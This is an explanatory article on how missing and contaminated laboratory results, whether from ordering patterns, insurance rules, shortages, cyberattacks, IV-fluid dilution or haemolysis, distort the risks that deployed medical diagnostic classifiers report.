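# Missing and corrupted test results in deployed diagnostic classifiers

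## What does a diagnostic classifier assume about the tests it receives?

A diagnostic classifier is a computer model that takes information about a patient, mostly test results, and returns the probability that the patient has a particular disease. Doctors can use that probability to decide whether to refer the patient, order more tests or begin treatment. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a guideline for reporting medical prediction models, separates diagnostic models, which estimate whether a condition is present, from prognostic models, which estimate whether something will happen later.

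Each input to the classifier is a feature, also called a "predictor" or "covariate" in medical papers. Here a feature is usually one test result, such as a white cell count. The panel is the full set of results that the developers built the classifier to use. They fit the classifier on training data, the records of patients whose diagnosis they already know, and a hospital then runs it on new patients. Collins and colleagues say that training data should ideally represent the population in whom the model will be used. Training data with only complete panels often fails that standard, because a research team can make sure that every training patient has every test, but a hospital has to work with whatever results come back.

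### A score with a term missing

A small example shows what goes wrong. Suppose a classifier uses three tests, A, B and C. The developers have standardised the results, so that 0 means an average result and 1 means one standard deviation above average. The fitted model is:

log-odds of disease = −2 + 2A + B + C

The odds are the probability that the patient is ill divided by the probability that the patient is well, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The software converts the log-odds back to a probability by computing 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)). A patient with A = 1.5, B = 0.5 and C = 0.5 has log-odds of −2 + 3 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, which is a risk of 0.88.

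If the result for A never arrives, the term 2A has no value, so the sum can't be calculated. Deleting the term doesn't solve this, because it gives the same answer as setting A to 0. The fitted weights also aren't enough to work out how disease depends on B and C alone. That requires knowing which values of A tend to accompany given values of B and C. The definitions in *Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) distinguish a model that requires every predictor from one that works from whichever predictors are present. The two are different functions because they use different evidence.

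Software usually has to show the doctor a number even when a test result is missing. A common shortcut is to replace the missing result with the average, which is 0 on a standardised scale. The log-odds then become −2 + 0 + 0.5 + 0.5 = −1, which gives a risk of 0.27. If the hospital acts on risks above one half, it will no longer act on this patient's risk, even though nothing about the patient's body has changed.

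### Missing results and corrupted results

*Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features* (Dekel, Shamir and Xiao, 2009, in the journal *Machine Learning*) describes a hypothetical team building an automatic diagnosis system in which each feature is the result of one medical test. The team performs every possible test on every patient in the training set, but a full set of results is highly unlikely once the system is in use. Technical difficulties prevent some tests, and patients' insurance policies cover different sets of tests. A blood sample may also become contaminated, which in effect replaces the features from that sample with random noise and leaves the patient's other features unchanged.

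They then remark that this corruption "is not adversarial, but it is not purely stochastic either". An insurer that declines to pay for a test isn't trying to fool the classifier, but the missing results aren't purely random, because everyone with the same policy is affected. The conference version, *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features* (Dekel and Shamir, 2008), gives the same medical example without this remark and says only that it is beneficial to be as robust as possible. Both versions train the classifier as if an opponent chose which results to corrupt, up to a fixed limit. The 2009 paper argues that a classifier able to tolerate such an opponent "will certainly be able to handle less deliberate forms of noise". That is reasonable for the yes-or-no prediction their method protects, as long as the real damage stays within the limit, but it doesn't guarantee that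 a stated risk, such as 0.27, is accurate.

Their example contains two kinds of fault. A missing result leaves an empty field, which the software can detect and then warn the doctor, switch to another model or ask for the test. A corrupted result does not measure the patient correctly, but nothing marks it as wrong. It is a number in the usual units and may be well inside the usual range. An uncovered test produces a missing result, and a contaminated sample produces corrupted ones. Technical trouble can produce either, depending on whether the analyser stops or keeps reporting bad numbers.

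Dekel and colleagues also model the two faults differently, setting a deleted feature to 0 and replacing a corrupted feature with a random draw. In their experiments, the draw comes from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the original feature, so a corrupted value looks about as plausible as a real one.

The table runs the same patient through each fault. For the corrupted case it supposes that A, truly 1.5, reads −0.5.

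| Situation | Value used for A | Log-odds | Risk shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete panel | 1.5 | 2 | 0.88 |
| A missing, nothing inserted | none | undefined | none |
| A missing, average inserted | 0 | −1 | 0.27 |
| A corrupted | −0.5 | −2 | 0.12 |

Filling in the average also makes the two faults harder to tell apart. The software detects that a result is missing, but once it writes a 0 into the record without a flag, nobody reading the record later can distinguish that 0 from a measured result that happened to be average.

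### Three ways for a result to go missing

The missingness mechanism is the process that determines which results are absent. Statisticians sort these mechanisms into three classes, whose names are easy to misunderstand at first. The classes cover missing results but not corrupted ones. The missingness pattern, M, records which of a patient's results are present and which are absent.

**Missing completely at random** means that M is unrelated to any of the patient's values, measured or not. *Multiple imputation for missing data in epidemiological and clinical research* (Sterne, White and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of blood pressure readings lost because an automatic monitor broke down. The patients without readings are then a random subset of all patients. This case is the easiest to handle, but it is uncommon. According to a 2019 review, *Methodological standards for the development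 and evaluation of clinical prediction rules*, missing values are usually related, directly or indirectly, to the patient's characteristics or disease.

**Missing at random** is a weaker condition. Missing values may differ systematically from recorded ones, as long as other recorded information fully explains the difference. In symbols, P(M | observed values, missing values) = P(M | observed values). *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?* (Bhaskaran and Smeeth, 2014) illustrates this with 100,000 simulated blood pressures. Young people without cardiovascular disease averaged 110 mmHg, and 80% of their readings were missing. Elderly people with cardiovascular disease averaged 135 mmHg, and only 10% of their readings were missing. The missing pressures were therefore lower on average than the recorded ones. But among people of the same age group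 and disease status, missing and recorded pressures had the same distribution, so those two facts are enough to estimate a missing reading without bias.

Results are **missing not at random** when the chance that a result is missing depends on what it would have been, even among patients whose recorded data are the same. Bhaskaran and Smeeth give the example of body mass index in general practice records. Doctors can see when a patient is overweight and are more likely to weigh that patient, so among patients of the same age, sex and medical history, the unrecorded values tend to be lower than the recorded ones.

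No analysis of the observed data can settle whether a result is missing at random or not at random, because that would require the missing values. Sterne and colleagues therefore describe "missing at random" as an assumption behind an analysis, not a property of the data. Whether the assumption holds also depends on which variables are recorded and included in the analysis. In one of their illustrations, people of high socioeconomic status are more likely to have their blood pressure measured and less likely to have high blood pressure. The readings can count as missing at random if the analysis includes socioeconomic status, but if it doesn't, estimates of the missing readings are too low. The insurance policies in Dekel and colleagues' example raise the same difficulty, since a panel made up only of test results contains no information about who pays for them.

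The same hospital practice can leave test results missing at random in the training data but not for new patients. In training data the diagnosis is recorded, so it counts as observed information, and results can still be missing at random even if their missingness depends on whether the patient is ill. A new patient's diagnosis is unknown. In that case, the formal definition in Catoire and colleagues requires the missingness pattern to be unrelated to both the diagnosis and the missing results, given what the doctor can see.

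### Why standard repairs stop at the bedside

Test results can be missing when developers build a model, when they validate it and when a hospital uses it. Much of the classical advice addresses the building stage, where the best-known technique is multiple imputation. As Sterne and colleagues describe it, the analyst makes several copies of the dataset, fills the gaps in each copy with plausible values drawn at random from what the observed data predict, fits the model to every copy and averages the estimates. Drawing several values for each missing result, instead of inserting one, carries the uncertainty about that result through to the final answer.

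Even on a large dataset this can go badly. Sterne and colleagues recount the development of QRISK, a British score for cardiovascular risk, from general practice records in which 70% of the values for HDL cholesterol were missing. The first published version found no relation between cholesterol and cardiovascular risk, a surprising result that disappeared when the researchers looked only at patients with complete records. One of the two main causes was that the imputation had left out the outcome. People who go on to develop heart disease have higher cholesterol on average, so an imputation that ignores who developed it gives them values that are too ordinary. (The other was a ratio computed from imputed values, which produced extreme numbers.)

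At the bedside there is one patient and no dataset to copy, and the outcome that QRISK's developers should have used is what the doctor wants to find out. Catoire and colleagues conclude that multiple imputation cannot generally be applied at deployment, and that a single new patient with a missing result needs a dedicated procedure. Research on such procedures in realistic conditions is recent. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025), a study of bloodstream infections from central venous lines, was to its authors' knowledge the first to compare imputation methods for dynamic prediction in realistic deployment settings. Dynamic prediction updates the risk estimate during a hospital stay. The study also warns that changes in clinical practice after training can alter the mechanism that causes results to be missing, a problem called missingness shift.

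### Ranking patients and stating their risk

Judging the harm from a missing result requires a measure of performance, and two are in general use. Discrimination is how well the predicted risks rank ill patients above healthy ones. Its usual measure is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For breast cancer, *Stability and interpretability of penalized logistic regression models* defines the AUC as the probability that the model gives a randomly selected malignant case a higher risk than a randomly selected benign one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

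A classifier is calibrated when its predicted risks match the observed rates of disease. For example, among patients with a predicted risk of 10%, 10 in 100 should have the disease (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019, *Calibration*). A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. If every risk predicted by a well-calibrated model were halved, the ranking, and therefore the AUC, would be unchanged, but patients would be shown risks half as high as they should be.

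Models that rank patients about equally well can still differ in calibration. Van Calster and colleagues cite a validation of two cardiovascular risk models in 2 million British patients, in which NICE Framingham had an AUC of 0.776 and QRISK2-2011 had 0.771. But NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, against 110 for the well-calibrated QRISK2-2011. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, a January 2026 comparison of five models for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis, found AUCs between 0.81 and 0.84 for all five, but two were clearly miscalibrated.

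Average-filling can damage both properties, as the three-test score shows. It can put patients in the wrong order of risk. A second patient with a complete panel of A = 0.4, B = 0.5 and C = 0.5 has a risk of 0.45 and now ranks above the first patient, whose risk is scored as 0.27 but would have been 0.88 with test A.

How much missing results damage calibration depends on why they are missing. Suppose the analyser for test A fails completely at random, and that A follows a bell curve unrelated to B and C. Patients with B = 0.5, C = 0.5 and no result for A would have had a range of A values, and averaging the model's risk over that range gives about 0.35. So about 35 in 100 of these patients are ill, while the software reports a risk of 0.27 for each of them. The figures differ because the curve that turns log-odds into risk bends, so the risk at the average A differs from the average risk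 across all values of A.

Suppose doctors skip test A mostly in patients who look well, so that the unmeasured values are one standard deviation lower on average, with the same spread, and the score is otherwise still accurate. Then about 13 in 100 of the patients with B = 0.5 and C = 0.5 are ill. The software still reports 0.27, which is about twice the true rate here but was too low in the hospital with the broken analyser.

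An evaluation that reports only the AUC can miss this error. In the hospital with the broken analyser, the classifier still ranks the patients who lack test A by B + C, which is the best ranking possible from those two results. The AUC among these patients would therefore be as high as B and C allow, even though their stated risks are wrong.

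## Why do some patients arrive without a test result?

A test result has to get through several steps before a classifier can use it. A doctor decides that the test is worth doing and orders it. An insurer or the patient agrees to pay, unless the state does. Staff take a sample, a laboratory measures it, and a computer system sends the number to the patient's record. The process can fail in five places:

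1. The doctor never orders the test.
2. The doctor orders it, but the insurer won't pay or the patient can't afford it.
3. The hospital or clinic can't perform it, because a machine is down, supplies have run out or the site never offered it.
4. The laboratory performs it, but the result doesn't reach the record that the classifier reads.
5. The result arrives after the classifier has already made its prediction.

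In all five cases the classifier receives the same empty field. The hospital's ordering system usually holds more detail, such as whether a test is still running or whether anyone ordered it, but a classifier that takes only results as inputs doesn't get that information.

Results also tend to be missing in groups. Doctors usually order a sodium level as part of a "metabolic panel", a set of tests on one blood sample that also includes potassium, glucose and markers of kidney function. If the doctor doesn't place that order, all of these results are missing.

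In the three-test score from the previous section, inserting the average for A alone lowered the patient's predicted risk from 0.88 to 0.27. If A and B belong to the same order, both are missing. Inserting both averages makes the log-odds −2 + 0 + 0 + 0.5 = −1.5, and the predicted risk falls to 0.18. The software also can no longer use B to estimate A.

### Tests that doctors don't order

Many results are missing because the doctor saw no need for the test. Zhang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Laboratory Test Ordering in Emergency Departments*, analysed 13,115 adult visits from a 2021 national survey of US emergency departments. They counted a visit as tested if the doctor ordered at least one of 20 common laboratory tests or groups of tests, and 59.3% of visits met that standard. By their counts, the rate was 73% for patients aged 65 and over and 49% for those under 40. Injuries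 such as a sprained ankle don't usually require a blood count, and doctors ordered a test in 32% of visits for an injury, compared with 70% of visits that involved no injury, poisoning or treatment complication.

The same counts show differences by insurance and race:

| Patients | Visits with at least one laboratory test |
|---|---|
| Medicare | 72% |
| Private insurance | 60% |
| Medicaid or the children's insurance programme | 54% |
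| Uninsured | 49% |
| White | 62% |
| Hispanic | 56% |
| Black | 55% |

Medicare is the US federal insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities, and Medicaid is the public programme for people on low incomes. The rates in the table are not adjusted for age or illness. The 72% for Medicare is almost the same as the 73% for everyone aged 65 and over, so it may reflect the patients' age rather than their insurance.

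Zhang and colleagues also trained four kinds of model to predict which visits would include a test. Insurance type helped all four, but on average it contributed only about a sixth to a third as much as age. Insurance can improve predictions even if it has no effect on the doctor's decision, because it is correlated with income, chronic illness and choice of hospital.

Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, came closer to a like-for-like comparison. They studied emergency visits by Black and White adults at two teaching hospitals, with 336,824 visits at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and 541,310 at Michigan Medicine in Ann Arbor. They paired each Black patient's visit with a White patient's visit at the same hospital, matching exactly on age, sex, main complaint and triage score. A nurse assigns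 the triage score, from 1 to 5, on arrival to show how urgently the patient needs care. They excluded visits without a match, which left 94,320 in Boston and 141,510 in Ann Arbor.

The table gives the testing rate for White patients minus the rate for Black patients in the matched visits, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Test | Boston | Ann Arbor |
|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 1.7 (1.1 to 2.4) | 2.0 (1.6 to 2.5) |
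| Metabolic panel | 1.5 (0.9 to 2.1) | 1.9 (1.4 to 2.4) |
| Blood culture | 0.9 (0.5 to 1.2) | 0.7 (0.4 to 1.1) |
| Troponin | −2.1 (−2.6 to −1.6) | −2.2 (−2.7 to −1.8) |

White patients were more likely to get the first three tests, but Black patients were more likely to be tested for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle and helps doctors diagnose heart attacks. In Boston, doctors ordered the test for 19.3% of the matched Black patients and 17.2% of the White ones. Chang and colleagues found no difference in the other three tests that was significant at both hospitals.

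These gaps are small in absolute terms, but larger in relative terms when few patients get the test. Doctors in Boston ordered a blood culture, which checks whether bacteria grow from a patient's blood, for 10.3% of White patients and 9.5% of Black patients, so the rate for Black patients was about 8% lower in relative terms. Triage scores could carry racial bias, so Chang and colleagues repeated the matching without them and got similar results.

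Before matching, the gap in blood counts in Boston was 9.1 points. Matching on age, sex, complaint and urgency removed most of it, and might also shrink the unadjusted differences in the national survey. The unmatched figures still matter to someone deploying a classifier, because it runs on all the patients who come in. In Boston, 39.5% of Black patients' visits had no blood count, against 30.4% of White patients' visits, so Black patients there were more often exposed to any harm a missing blood count does to a prediction. The Boston records are also part of MIMIC-IV, which Chang and colleagues describe as one of the most widely used clinical datasets for training AI models. They warn of a further problem when developers label untested patients as healthy, which bears on how to validate a classifier.

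Neither study shows why doctors didn't order the tests. Chang and colleagues didn't match on insurance, existing illnesses or medical history, and they couldn't tell whether the group with fewer tests had too few or the other group had too many. Zhang and colleagues also didn't judge which tests were appropriate. A patient's refusal, a crowded department or a hospital protocol could all produce the same record as a doctor's bias.

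The urgency of a visit can make staff record some features more often and others less often. In the national survey, staff were more likely to record temperature, pulse and oxygen level for sicker patients. But the pain score was missing from 38.3% of visits, and more often for people who came by ambulance, perhaps because staff had more urgent things to do. A classifier that used both features would therefore tend to lack the oxygen level in mild cases and the pain score in severe ones.

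### What US insurers agree to pay for

Someone still has to pay for a test after a doctor orders it. US insurers control testing through coverage lists, medical necessity rules and advance approval requirements, each of which tends to affect different tests.

Federal law bars Medicare from paying for services that are not "reasonable and necessary", according to *Requirements for Ordering and Following Orders* from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the programme. The regulation that applies this to testing, eCFR's *Diagnostic x-ray tests, diagnostic laboratory tests, and other diagnostic tests*, generally requires the treating clinician to order the test and use the result to manage a specific medical problem. The clinician must also record in the patient's notes why the test was necessary.

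If a hospital orders a test only to fill a gap in a diagnostic classifier's panel, the test might therefore not qualify. The treating doctor would have to show that the result mattered for managing that patient's problem, and the software's need for the result may not be enough.

Medicare also has 23 national coverage rules for some common laboratory tests, which depend on the reason for the test. CMS built one claims program so that its regional contractors would apply them the same way nationwide. The rules cover thyroid tests, serum iron, blood glucose and glycated haemoglobin, a measure of long-term blood sugar. The doctor gives the reason for the test as a standard diagnosis code. Fu Associates' *Medicare National Coverage Determinations (NCD) Coding Policy Manual and Change Report (ICD-10-CM)* (2026) lists codes for which Medicare never pays for a diagnostic laboratory test, usually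 because the purpose is screening, meaning a check on someone without symptoms. Some screening tests have exceptions.

So the same thyroid test can be payable for one patient and not for another, depending on the reason written on the order. These rules tend to keep people with no documented sign of disease from getting inexpensive outpatient tests, which could seriously limit a classifier meant to catch disease early. The rules can also change while a classifier is in use, since CMS updates the software as often as quarterly.

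Coverage rules lead to missing results mostly by discouraging tests before they are done. For a code on the never-covered list, the laboratory may bill the patient without billing Medicare first, and a patient who learns this in time may decide against the test. A denied claim doesn't remove a result, because the laboratory has already done the test. CMS denies a claim under review if the paperwork doesn't show that the test was necessary and the ordering clinician doesn't supply the relevant records when asked.

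The same caution applies to the best-known statistics on insurance denials. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found in *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) that insurers denied 19% of claims from in-network providers in 2024. The report covers plans that people buy for themselves on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace. The 19% figure doesn't measure missing test results, because every one of those claims came after the service. Only 5% of the reasons that insurers gave were about medical necessity and 9% were about a lack of prior approval or referral, while 25% were administrative, such as duplicate claims or missing information. Insurers also don't report which types of service they refused to pay for.

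Prior authorisation can stop a test from happening. Here the doctor must get the insurer's approval before providing the service, or the insurer won't cover it. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) has figures for 2025 from the largest insurers in three markets:

| Type of plan | Standard requests denied | Appealed denials overturned |
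|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage (private plans that provide Medicare benefits) | 12% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 47% |
| Federal marketplace plans | 18% | 43% |

Patients and doctors rarely appeal denials, so most stand, even though insurers reverse many of those that are appealed. Denial rates also vary widely between insurers, and can vary between one insurer's plans. In marketplace plans, GuideWell denied 3% of standard requests and Centene denied 25%. UnitedHealth denied 11% in Medicaid and 21% in the marketplace. Two patients with the same symptoms and the same doctor may therefore have different chances of getting an expensive test.

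These percentages don't give the number of lost tests, because insurers don't have to publish how many requests they receive. KFF found in earlier work on Medicare Advantage that insurers requiring approval more often tended to deny a smaller share of requests, so they issued about as many denials per member as other insurers.

The published figures also don't separate blood tests from surgery or scans, but there is some evidence about which services require prior authorisation. Freed, Biniek and colleagues (2026) found in *Medicare Advantage in 2026* that 99% of members were in plans that required it for at least some services. Plans mostly required it for expensive care, such as hospital stays, and only 6% of members needed it for preventive services. A classifier that relies on a costly scan or genetic test is therefore probably more exposed to missing results than one that relies on a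 blood count.

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, rarely uses prior authorisation. In January 2026, however, the government began testing it for an additional set of services in six states, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. If a classifier relies on results from any of those services, some of them could start to go missing, but only in those states.

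### What patients can afford

Even when the insurer agrees to pay, the patient may owe part of the bill. Many US plans have a deductible, an amount that the patient must spend each year before the insurer starts to pay for most care. After that, the patient may still owe a fixed fee or a percentage of the price. These charges, called cost-sharing, can lead patients to skip any test that isn't free to them, and the effect can vary over the year. Someone who skips a scan in January, when the deductible has just reset, might accept the same scan in November after meeting the deductible.

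US surveys suggest that cost keeps many people from care. In 2024, 17% of adults delayed or went without care because of cost, according to KFF's *How Does Cost Affect Access to Health Care?* (2026). In 2025, 15% of adults skipped a doctor's visit because of cost and 10% skipped follow-up care, according to USAFacts' *How many people skip medical treatment due to healthcare costs?* Among adults without insurance, 45% skipped some form of care. The share was higher in a 2025 poll described by Fortune (2026), in which about 3 in 10 adults said that they or someone in their household had not sought treatment because of the expense. Including other household members would raise the figure.

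These figures cover care in general and mix two situations that affect a classifier differently. The classifier makes no prediction for a person who never sees a doctor, because that person isn't in the hospital's data. A person who sees a doctor but skips the follow-up test is in the data, with a result missing. The 10% who skipped follow-up care are closer to the second situation, although follow-up care includes much more than tests.

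In a Prevent Cancer Foundation survey reported by The Washington Times (2026), 35% of adults who had missed at least one recommended cancer screening test cited cost. An insurance dispute can also leave a patient without a result. Fortune described an Arizona man whose 50-year-old wife was fighting her insurer over a preventive colonoscopy that her doctor had recommended. Until they settle the dispute, a classifier for bowel disease would have no colonoscopy result for her, even though she and her doctor both want the test done.

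In England, the National Health Service (NHS) is mostly tax-funded and doesn't charge patients for blood tests that its doctors order, so patients have no deductible to meet and no claim for an insurer to reject. Results can still be missing because a doctor didn't order the test, the patient is waiting for a scan, or the local laboratory can't do the test. Missing results in England therefore depend less on a patient's insurance and more on where the patient lives. If developers used US records to decide how a classifier should handle missing results, it could encounter quite different gaps in an English hospital, even if the patients there were identical to those in the US records.

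### Equipment, supplies and computers

Some results are missing because the test could not be done. Kappen, van Klei and colleagues (2018) note in *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* that a device needed to measure one of a model's features may be unavailable when the hospital runs the model.

A large laboratory analyser measures many substances from one tube of blood, so a breakdown holds up all of those results for every patient whose sample is waiting. The laboratory may have a second machine or send samples elsewhere, so many breakdowns delay results by hours rather than losing them permanently. Staff usually test the most urgent samples first, so even a random mechanical fault affects less urgent patients more.

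A classifier can also miss results from backup equipment. Emergency departments often have a small blood-gas machine near the bedside that can measure sodium, potassium and glucose. The doctor can read the sodium level, but the hospital's record may store it under a different name from the main laboratory's. If the developers linked the classifier only to the main laboratory's field, the classifier won't receive the result.

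Other sites never run the test themselves. A small clinic may run a few simple tests and send the rest to a distant laboratory, so the same specialised results will be absent or late for all its patients. Training data collected only at large teaching hospitals may contain no examples of this pattern.

A supply shortage can make one test unavailable while the rest of the panel continues. In July 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration warned hospitals about a shortage of Becton Dickinson's BACTEC blood culture bottles. For a blood culture, staff put the patient's blood into a bottle of nutrients and place it in a machine that detects bacterial growth. BACTEC machines need bottles made for them, so hospitals that used them couldn't simply switch to another brand. The agency advised hospitals to save the bottles for patients at the highest risk of a bloodstream infection.

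The shortage affected who got tested but not who was ill. Patients with moderate risk, who would have had a culture in May, might not have had one in August, though their blood counts and metabolic panels still arrived as usual. A nearby hospital with another manufacturer's machines might have seen no direct effect, so whether a patient lost this result could depend on which machines the hospital had bought years earlier.

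A computer failure can disrupt testing for many more patients. On 3 June 2024, criminals attacked Synnovis, which provides laboratory services to NHS hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. They used ransomware, software that locks an organisation's computer systems until the organisation pays. Synnovis lost access to many of its systems and could process far fewer tests. Hospitals reserved the remaining capacity for urgent cases, and family doctors across several boroughs lost most routine blood tests. NHS England counted more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 planned procedures postponed at the two most affected hospital trusts. Full recovery took months.

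In June 2025 King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust said that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption, and that a long wait for a blood test result was one of several contributing factors.

The attackers in this case wanted money and had no interest in fooling a diagnostic classifier, but any classifier in those hospitals that depended on blood tests would still have lost most of its panel at once. The attack affected many hospitals and practices together because they all relied on the same provider. A neighbouring hospital can't act as a backup if its samples go to the same laboratory.

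### Results that exist but don't reach the classifier

Sometimes the hospital has the information, but in a form that the classifier can't use. Kappen and colleagues had this problem at the University Medical Center Utrecht in the Netherlands, with a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. Some operations raise the risk, so the type of surgery was one of the model's features. It was often missing because the hospital recorded the operation only as free text, which the model couldn't read, although the anaesthetist knew what the operation was. The software calculated the risk during anaesthesia, when nobody could ask the patient about other missing items, such as smoking or earlier episodes of nausea.

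In other cases the result is in another hospital's records. Cross, Choma and Onofrey (2024), in *Bias in medical AI*, note that patients with low socioeconomic status are more likely to receive care at several institutions, which may keep separate electronic records. These patients also receive fewer diagnostic tests for certain chronic diseases, so a result may be missing either because the test was never done or because another institution holds it.

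Cross and colleagues give the example of software that helps an emergency department decide who needs a bed most urgently, based partly on earlier diagnoses such as heart failure. If another hospital made that diagnosis, the software has no record of it and assigns the patient a lower risk, as if they had never had heart failure. This gap is harder to notice than an empty field for a blood test, because a list with a missing diagnosis looks the same as a healthier patient's list.

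Some results are also missing because the test hasn't finished. A blood culture often takes a day or more to show growth, so a classifier that runs in a patient's first hour at the hospital can't have the result. The finished record does contain it, often filed under the time when staff took the sample. Developers who build their training data from finished records can therefore mistake the result for something that was available in the first hour. If they do, the trained classifier relies on a feature that will be missing for every new patient.

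### Which results disappear together

The table shows how each cause affects a panel. The durations for breakdowns, shortages and outages are rough ranges because they depend on the hospital and the fault.

| Cause | Tests that vanish together | Patients affected | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor doesn't order | Everything in one order, such as a whole metabolic panel | More often younger patients and those with injuries; some differences by race remain after matching | Usually the whole visit |
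| Coverage and medical-necessity rules | Individual outpatient tests, such as thyroid, iron or glycated haemoglobin | People without a documented reason that the insurer accepts | Until the reason or the rule changes |
| Prior authorisation | Mostly expensive services, so probably scans before blood counts | Members of plans that require it | About a day for a typical decision; often permanent after a denial |
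| Cost to the patient | Any test with a charge, or every test if the patient stays away | Uninsured people and those with high deductibles | Until the patient can pay or meets the deductible |
| Analyser breakdown | All tests run on that machine | Everyone sampled at the time, especially less urgent cases | Hours to days |
| Test not available on site | The same specialised tests each time | Everyone treated at that site | Until an outside laboratory reports, or permanently |
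| Supply shortage | Only tests that need the scarce item | Patients below the hospital's priority threshold | Weeks to months |
| Computer outage or cyberattack | Most laboratory results, at every site that shares the system | Everyone in the area, especially non-urgent cases | Hours to months |
| Result unreadable or held elsewhere | Free-text details, past diagnoses and earlier results | Often patients who use several hospitals | Until someone links or converts the records |
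| Slow test | Cultures and samples sent to distant laboratories | Everyone whose prediction comes early in the visit | Hours to days |

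## How does a contaminated sample change the results?

A classifier can also receive a full panel with some wrong numbers. The cause is often a pre-analytical error, meaning that something happened to the blood sample before the laboratory measured it. In *Errors within the total laboratory testing process*, Mrazek, Lippi and colleagues (2020) attribute 62% to 68% of laboratory errors to the pre-analytical stage and 13% to 15% to the measurement itself. After a pre-analytical error, the analyser may be working perfectly, but the sample no longer matches the patient's blood.

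### Dilution by intravenous fluid

Many hospital patients have a catheter, a thin tube in a vein through which staff give fluids and drugs. Staff sometimes draw blood from the same tube. If they don't pause the infusion and throw away the first few millilitres of blood, some of the fluid ends up in the sample.

The mixture ratio, m, is the share of the sample that is contaminating fluid. Each measured concentration is then a weighted average:

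measured value = (1 − m) × true value + m × concentration in the fluid

Intravenous fluids contain no blood cells, so for a blood count the second term is zero and every count shrinks by the same factor. At a mixture ratio of 0.14, a haemoglobin of 8.0 g/dL reads as 6.9 (0.86 × 8.0). Doctors commonly transfuse red blood cells when haemoglobin falls below 7, so this patient may get a transfusion because of the fluid in the tube. The white cell count falls from 10.0 to 8.6 and the platelet count from 200 to 172. Even less fluid can matter near a threshold. Shean, Maucione and Spies, in *Intravenous fluid-induced specimen contamination and detection strategies in clinical laboratories*, give an example in which a 5% dilution lowers a haemoglobin of 7.2 to about 6.8.

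In a metabolic panel, the direction of the error depends on the contaminating fluid. The table applies the formula to one patient at a mixture ratio of 0.10, using the fluid compositions that Shean and colleagues list. Normal saline is salt water, lactated Ringer's is a salt solution closer to the composition of blood, and dextrose is a sugar.

| Result | True value | 10% normal saline | 10% lactated Ringer's | 10% dextrose in water |
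|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium (mmol/L) | 140 | 141 | 139 | 126 |
| Chloride (mmol/L) | 104 | 109 | 105 | 94 |
| Potassium (mmol/L) | 4.0 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Calcium (mg/dL) | 9.0 | 8.1 | 8.6 | 8.1 |
| Creatinine (mg/dL) | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Glucose (mg/dL) | 100 | 90 | 90 | 590 |

The dextrose sample suggests severe diabetes, and a doctor who gave insulin for it could dangerously lower the patient's real glucose. The Ringer's sample looks almost normal, so this contamination is hard to notice.

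Contamination moves each result towards the concentration in the fluid, so the direction of the error also depends on the patient's true value. Saline contains 154 mmol/L of sodium, so 10% saline raises a sodium of 120 to 123 but lowers one of 160 to 159. Contamination can therefore hide an abnormal result as well as create one. *Impact and frequency of IV fluid contamination on basic metabolic panel results* (Spies and Farnsworth, 2024) simulated contamination in 928,742 metabolic panels from a hospital in St. Louis. With 10% saline, 51% of calcium results and 21% of potassium results would have carried the wrong flag (normal, abnormal or critical). Among patients whose potassium was truly high, 6.7% would have appeared normal.

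Real cases may only partly fit the formula. In *Spurious life-threatening hypermagnesemia caused by a preanalytical error*, Rolić, Pavlić and Sarić (2026) describe a 57-year-old woman in intensive care in Croatia. Staff drew her blood through a line that was still delivering magnesium in a glucose solution. Her magnesium measured 21.52 mmol/L, a level incompatible with life, but only 0.98 mmol/L in a second sample 90 minutes later. Sodium was 22% lower in the first sample than in the second, chloride 25% lower and potassium 14% lower, roughly what you would expect from dilution by a fifth or a quarter. But calcium was only 2% lower. Rolić and colleagues don't explain this, and the patient's own levels may have changed between the two samples.

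### Burst red cells and tube additives

Rough handling can burst red blood cells in the needle, the tube or the transport system. This bursting, called haemolysis, releases the cells' contents into the surrounding fluid, which laboratories use for most chemistry measurements. Red cells contain about 23 times as much potassium as that fluid, 40 times as much of the enzyme AST and 160 times as much of the enzyme LDH, according to *Determination of the Optimal Wavelength of the Hemolysis Index Measurement*. Doctors use AST to look for liver damage and LDH as a general sign of tissue damage, so results from a badly handled sample can look like organ injury.

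Sodium, chloride and glucose results fall because these substances are less concentrated inside red cells than outside, and the escaping contents dilute them. The released haemoglobin can also disturb a test's chemistry or its colour reading, as *Challenges of providing biochemistry results in a patient with Evans syndrome* explains. For *When Hemolysis Misleads*, researchers burst cells in part of each child's blood sample and compared it with the untouched part. LDH and AST rose most, followed by potassium and the muscle enzyme CK. Amylase and alkaline phosphatase fell, and the liver enzyme GGT showed no consistent change. Several results changed substantially even in the mildest haemolysis category.

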